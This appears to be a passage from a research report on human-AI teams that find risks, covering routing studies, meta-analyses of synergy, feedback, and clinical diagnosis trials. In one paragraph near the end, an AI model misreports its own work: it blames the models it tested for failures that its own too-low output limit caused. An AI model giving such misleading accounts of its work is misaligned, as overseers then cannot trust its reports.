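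The researchers call these comparisons observational. They collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Eleven people made all 1,920 unaided judgements about the household robot, an average of 175 each, while 43 people split the same number with Gemini's help. The unaided raters therefore had far more practice, and practice improved accuracy in the fact-checking study. This could explain part of the fall in accuracy on detailed unsafe plans, from 89.7% unaided to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. But more skilled or practised raters should do better on all kinds of items. With both kinds of help, accuracy fell where the model was wrong and rose where it was right, so it is more likely that people followed the AI.

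Small errors in handling the data could also have reversed some results. At first, unaided answers on one dataset came from panels of about seven people and assisted answers from panels of about three, which made assistance look worse than it was. On another dataset, software discarded 25.8% of unaided ratings because of their format but almost none of the subtask group's, which made the subtasks look better. The researchers found and corrected both errors.

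Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine treats groups of people differently. But Sonnet's answers lowered accuracy on factual questions by 26.3 points, probably because the version that helped people couldn't search the web.

### Why real choosers did so badly

A human-AI team can benefit from people's judgments only if it can tell when to believe them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports 260 routing set-ups, which varied in dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting that measure, and pairing of people with a model. For each set-up, the researchers used the rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing, but the average result was still 0.3 points below the better single source. Over the whole test set, the best combination of Sonnet and unaided people beat Sonnet alone by about one point,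 while perfect choices between the two would have gained 12.

The models' stated confidence was too weak a guide to whether their answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were paired at random, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%. For Gemini the figure was 68%. Models could also be consistently wrong. On unsafe orders to the robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, and the rule based on agreement among its answers chose Sonnet's answer every time. One rule fitted to Gemini always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

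The researchers also had another AI read each question and decide who should answer it. This rule and the agreement-based one each missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the robot and deception items, but only 3% or 4% on the rest. Human checking would be especially valuable on the robot and deception items, because an undetected error could let a robot do something dangerous or an AI deceive its user.

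### What this means for a scaffold

The same loss could occur when people start from an AI-written risk log. In the hypothetical plant, people working alone find 20 hazards, including 14 that the AI misses. If reading the AI's list reduced that 14 in the same proportion as Sonnet's answers reduced corrections, from 36.7% to 20.6%, people would find only 8 of them. With the AI's 12 added, their list would still have 20 hazards, so a comparison with unaided people would show no loss. But merging the AI's list with one that people had made on their own would have given 26.

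The actual loss might be smaller, because people writing a list can keep the AI's items as well as their own. The agency's hybrid team also had to look for risks that Claude had missed, while raters in the October suite had no similar task. A fair test of a scaffold would count the real risks people find that are not on the AI's list, both when they see the list first and when they don't.

The fact-checking study suggests that an AI could instead collect incident reports, drawings and maintenance records for a safety team and hold back its own list of risks until the team has written one, as the psychological research also recommends. Experienced teams may benefit less, since the evidence stopped helping Jain and colleagues' raters once they had practised.

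## Meta-analyses of human-AI teams

Experiments on human-AI teams have had mixed results. In some, the team did better than both people alone and AI alone, while in others AI alone did better than the team. A *meta-analysis* combines many experiments to estimate the average result and find which conditions are associated with better results. The experiments in the meta-analyses below range from classifying images to writing stories, so most are only indirectly relevant to listing risks.

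### The average team

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

Some of these experiments measured accuracy, some measured errors and others had judges rate quality. To combine them, the researchers converted each result into an *effect size*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If teams examining the hypothetical plant find 23 hazards on average, people alone find 20, and results typically vary by 5 between attempts, the effect size is 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers used a version called Hedges' g, which adjusts for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

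Compared with people alone, human-AI teams had an average effect size of 0.64. If results follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. Compared with the better of the people or the AI, teams had an average effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so using the better of the two alone would have worked slightly better on average. Results varied widely. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 comparisons.

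The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the effects showed a pattern that can arise when researchers don't publish disappointing results. The comparison with the better of people or AI alone didn't show this pattern.

Neither figure measures the team against a merged list. At the plant, the merged list had 26 hazards, so the teams that listed 23 would have an effect size of −0.6 against it. Even a clearly positive average for synergy would therefore not show that people should look for risks with the AI instead of merging separate lists.

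### Creating a list and judging it

Average synergy was 0.19 in creation tasks and −0.27 in decision tasks. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not. That estimate came from only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48.

Under Vaccaro and colleagues' definitions, writing a risk list is a creation task, and judging whether each item belongs on it is a decision task. A team that keeps every item avoids most of the decisions. But if a manager wants only the ten most important risks, the team has to decide which ones to keep.

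Even the creation tasks can differ from listing risks. In one, people edited an AI's summaries of online posts. Judges gave the edited summaries 5.5 out of 7, the AI's originals 4.7, and summaries that people wrote themselves 5.8. A weak draft can make the final summary worse, but weak items on an AI's risk list lower recall only if they distract people from finding other risks.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks went better because they combine work that needs human insight with routine work that AI does well. Writing a risk log fits this description. An AI can write the standard entries about expired logins and slow pages, which leaves people more time for risks specific to the client.

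The supplementary figures suggest another explanation, which is that creation tasks may have gone better simply because the AI systems of the time were worse at them. In creation tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by 0.52, so people were probably better than the AI on average. In decision tasks, teams beat the AI by only 0.22 and people by 0.65, so the AI was probably better. The researchers analysed each factor separately, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

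### Who is better alone

The relative skill of people and the AI affected synergy more than the type of task did. Synergy averaged 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI alone, and −0.54 when the AI did better.

The AI did better than people in 249 of the 370 comparisons. Weighting the two averages by the share of comparisons in each group gives about −0.21, close to the overall result of −0.23. If people and AI had each been better in half of the comparisons, the same calculation would give −0.04. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks and AI systems researchers chose.

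Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This judgment would matter a great deal, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. But the "dominance trap" calculation showed that the same pattern can arise even if people can't tell when the AI is right.

The agency's hybrid team fits the general pattern, since people alone documented far more risks there than the AI did. If the AI had found more risks than the people, the pattern would predict that the team would do worse than the AI alone. But a team that keeps the AI's whole risk list cannot have lower recall than the AI. The loss would have to come from people deleting or ignoring the AI's correct items, or from the time they spend on a list they hardly improve.

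### Learning when to trust the AI

People might work better with an AI if they could find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues checked how many of the same 74 studies gave people that chance in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025). Only 10 had any condition with *outcome feedback*, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice.

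| Conditions | Comparisons | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Overall, the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback is related to synergy as if it isn't, which is weak evidence of a relationship. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, they are 21 times as likely. Among those without explanations, the data are slightly more likely if there is no relationship.

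This pattern makes sense if an explanation gives people something to check. If an engineer reads that the AI flagged a valve because of its age, and then learns that the valve was sound, she may trust the AI less about old valves. If she never learns whether the valve was sound, the explanation can only make the AI's claim more or less convincing. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers got no such benefit from the AI's reasoning, and they tended to follow its verdicts whether they were right or wrong.

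None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original meta-analysis's other factors included in turn, and feedback was still associated with higher synergy. The result for explanations with feedback still depends on 24 comparisons from at most 10 studies. (Their counts imply 172 comparisons with explanations, while the original paper lists 142.)

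### Why feedback on missed risks is slow

A participant in an image-classification experiment can see the right answer a second after choosing, but someone who lists risks may wait years to find out whether the list was right. A real hazard with a 2% chance of causing an accident each year has an 82% chance of causing none in ten years. An engineer who deleted that hazard from the AI's list would therefore probably see no accident in that time and believe she had been right.

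Prevention can also keep a team from learning whether a risk it listed was real. If the team keeps "operator misreads gauge" on its list and the plant installs a clearer gauge, nobody finds out whether an operator would have misread the old one. The result looks the same if the risk was a false alarm, because nothing happens in either case. When an accident does occur, the people who wrote the list may have moved to other jobs.

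Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. This is less of a problem for a web team than for a chemical plant, since the agency's AI-only team ran into seven unlisted problems within one project. But that team learned only about problems that occurred, and a project provides perhaps a dozen cases instead of hundreds.

A company could create faster feedback by having teams practise on finished projects. The teams would see the original plans and the AI's list of risks with its reasons, decide what to add or delete, and then read what went wrong. The projects would have to be ones the AI had no information about, since a model with access to the accident report would look better than it is. Planted faults would give even clearer answers, though people might learn to find planted faults rather than real ones.

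### Whether language models changed the averages

The 2024 meta-analysis provides little evidence about today's chatbots. Of its 370 comparisons, 198 used deep learning, the technique behind both language models and image classifiers, and 107 used simpler statistical models. The other 65 were "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which researchers simulate the AI.

The average synergy it found rose from −0.56 in studies from 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. If the trend had continued, newer teams would now do clearly better than either people or AI alone.

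Human-AI teams don't identify more risks than people or AI alone, according to Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. This meta-analysis from October 2026 covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data, and they will keep adding new studies. By late October they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

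| Meta-analysis | AI in the experiments | Team against people alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | Mostly not generative | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | Generative only | 0.53 | −0.35 |

The new averages are close to the old ones. The new synergy estimate is lower, but the confidence intervals overlap, and excluding eight unusual experiments changes it from −0.35 to −0.20. The estimate also uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not test the AI alone.

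The advantage human-AI teams had on creation tasks may have faded. In the new data, people and AI did about equally well on creation tasks, while AI did much better on decisions. This time, Vaccaro and colleagues do not list task type among the factors they associate with synergy. If teams used to do better on creation tasks because AI was weak at them, we would expect that advantage to fade as AI caught up with people.

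In meta-analyses, synergy is associated with dividing the work, for example by giving people and AI different subtasks. The 2024 analysis included only three such experiments. In one, physical therapists corrected the details an AI used to assess patients. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 93%. A team could divide risk identification in the same way, with the AI searching maintenance records while people inspect the plant. However, the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the chance of a false positive, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

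Automated extraction could also introduce errors. When a model from another company checked 30 papers at each stage, it agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full review, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples.

### Ideas and diagnoses

Two narrower meta-analyses cover tasks closer to listing risks. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies, in which 8,214 participants did tasks such as thinking of new products or unusual uses for a brick. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. People's ideas were more creative with AI than without it (effect size 0.27), and AI alone was about as creative as people alone (−0.05). The analysis didn't compare human-AI teams to AI alone.

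The largest effect was on diversity, which fell by 0.86 when people used AI. A person may have a better idea with AI's help, but it is more likely to resemble someone else's. This supports the earlier concern that separate teams could end up with similar risk lists.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy, and the confidence interval from those two was wide enough to include almost any effect. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

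A newer trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested clinicians on difficult kidney cases, using a stronger model and short lists of diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of cases for clinicians alone, 57.5% for clinicians with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's suggestions, so the gap between clinicians with AI and GPT-5 alone came mostly from correct diagnoses that the clinicians didn't adopt or didn't see.

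Merging the clinicians' three diagnoses with GPT-5's three would have avoided this loss. The combined list would have contained the correct diagnosis in at least 77.1% of cases, but with up to six diagnoses to investigate. The clinicians could list only three, like a team that reports only its top risks.

Other trials found the same order. In one by Everett and colleagues, doctors with conventional resources scored 75%, doctors working with AI in two different ways scored 82% and 85%, and the AI alone scored 90%. These trials test reasoning on written cases, and *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, points out that they don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. A written case already contains the facts that a doctor would otherwise have to ask for. Similarly, an engineer may contribute facts to a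 risk list that nobody had written down, and tests like these don't measure that contribution.

### What people can still add

*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments probably used models that were out of date by October 2026. If the relative skill of people and AI matters as much as the 2024 results suggest, better models should make synergy rarer in tasks where people used to outperform AI.

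People still outperform AI at some kinds of work. Epoch AI tested models on its own regular tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models in October met 65% of Epoch's requirements for its employees. These models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgment. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the employee standard.

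One of the October failures resembles a missed risk. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its experiment. A person reviewing the plan might have asked whether the limit was high enough.

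However, the lead is shrinking. Epoch removed one charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on freelance projects, in which judges compare an AI's work with a paid professional's. The best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test began, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Both tests measure AI working alone, so they show where AI makes mistakes that people would need to correct, but not whether people would notice them.

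How much people add to a risk list depends on what the AI misses. In the hypothetical plant, people add 14 hazards to the AI's list. Now consider a better model that finds 30 of the 40 hazards. If people are no better than before and the two still find hazards independently, people add only 5, about a third as many for the same hours of work. Another 5 remain for the team to discover together. The five hazards people add could still justify the work if they include some that appear in no document the AI can read, such as a valve that operators have learned to hold shut by hand.
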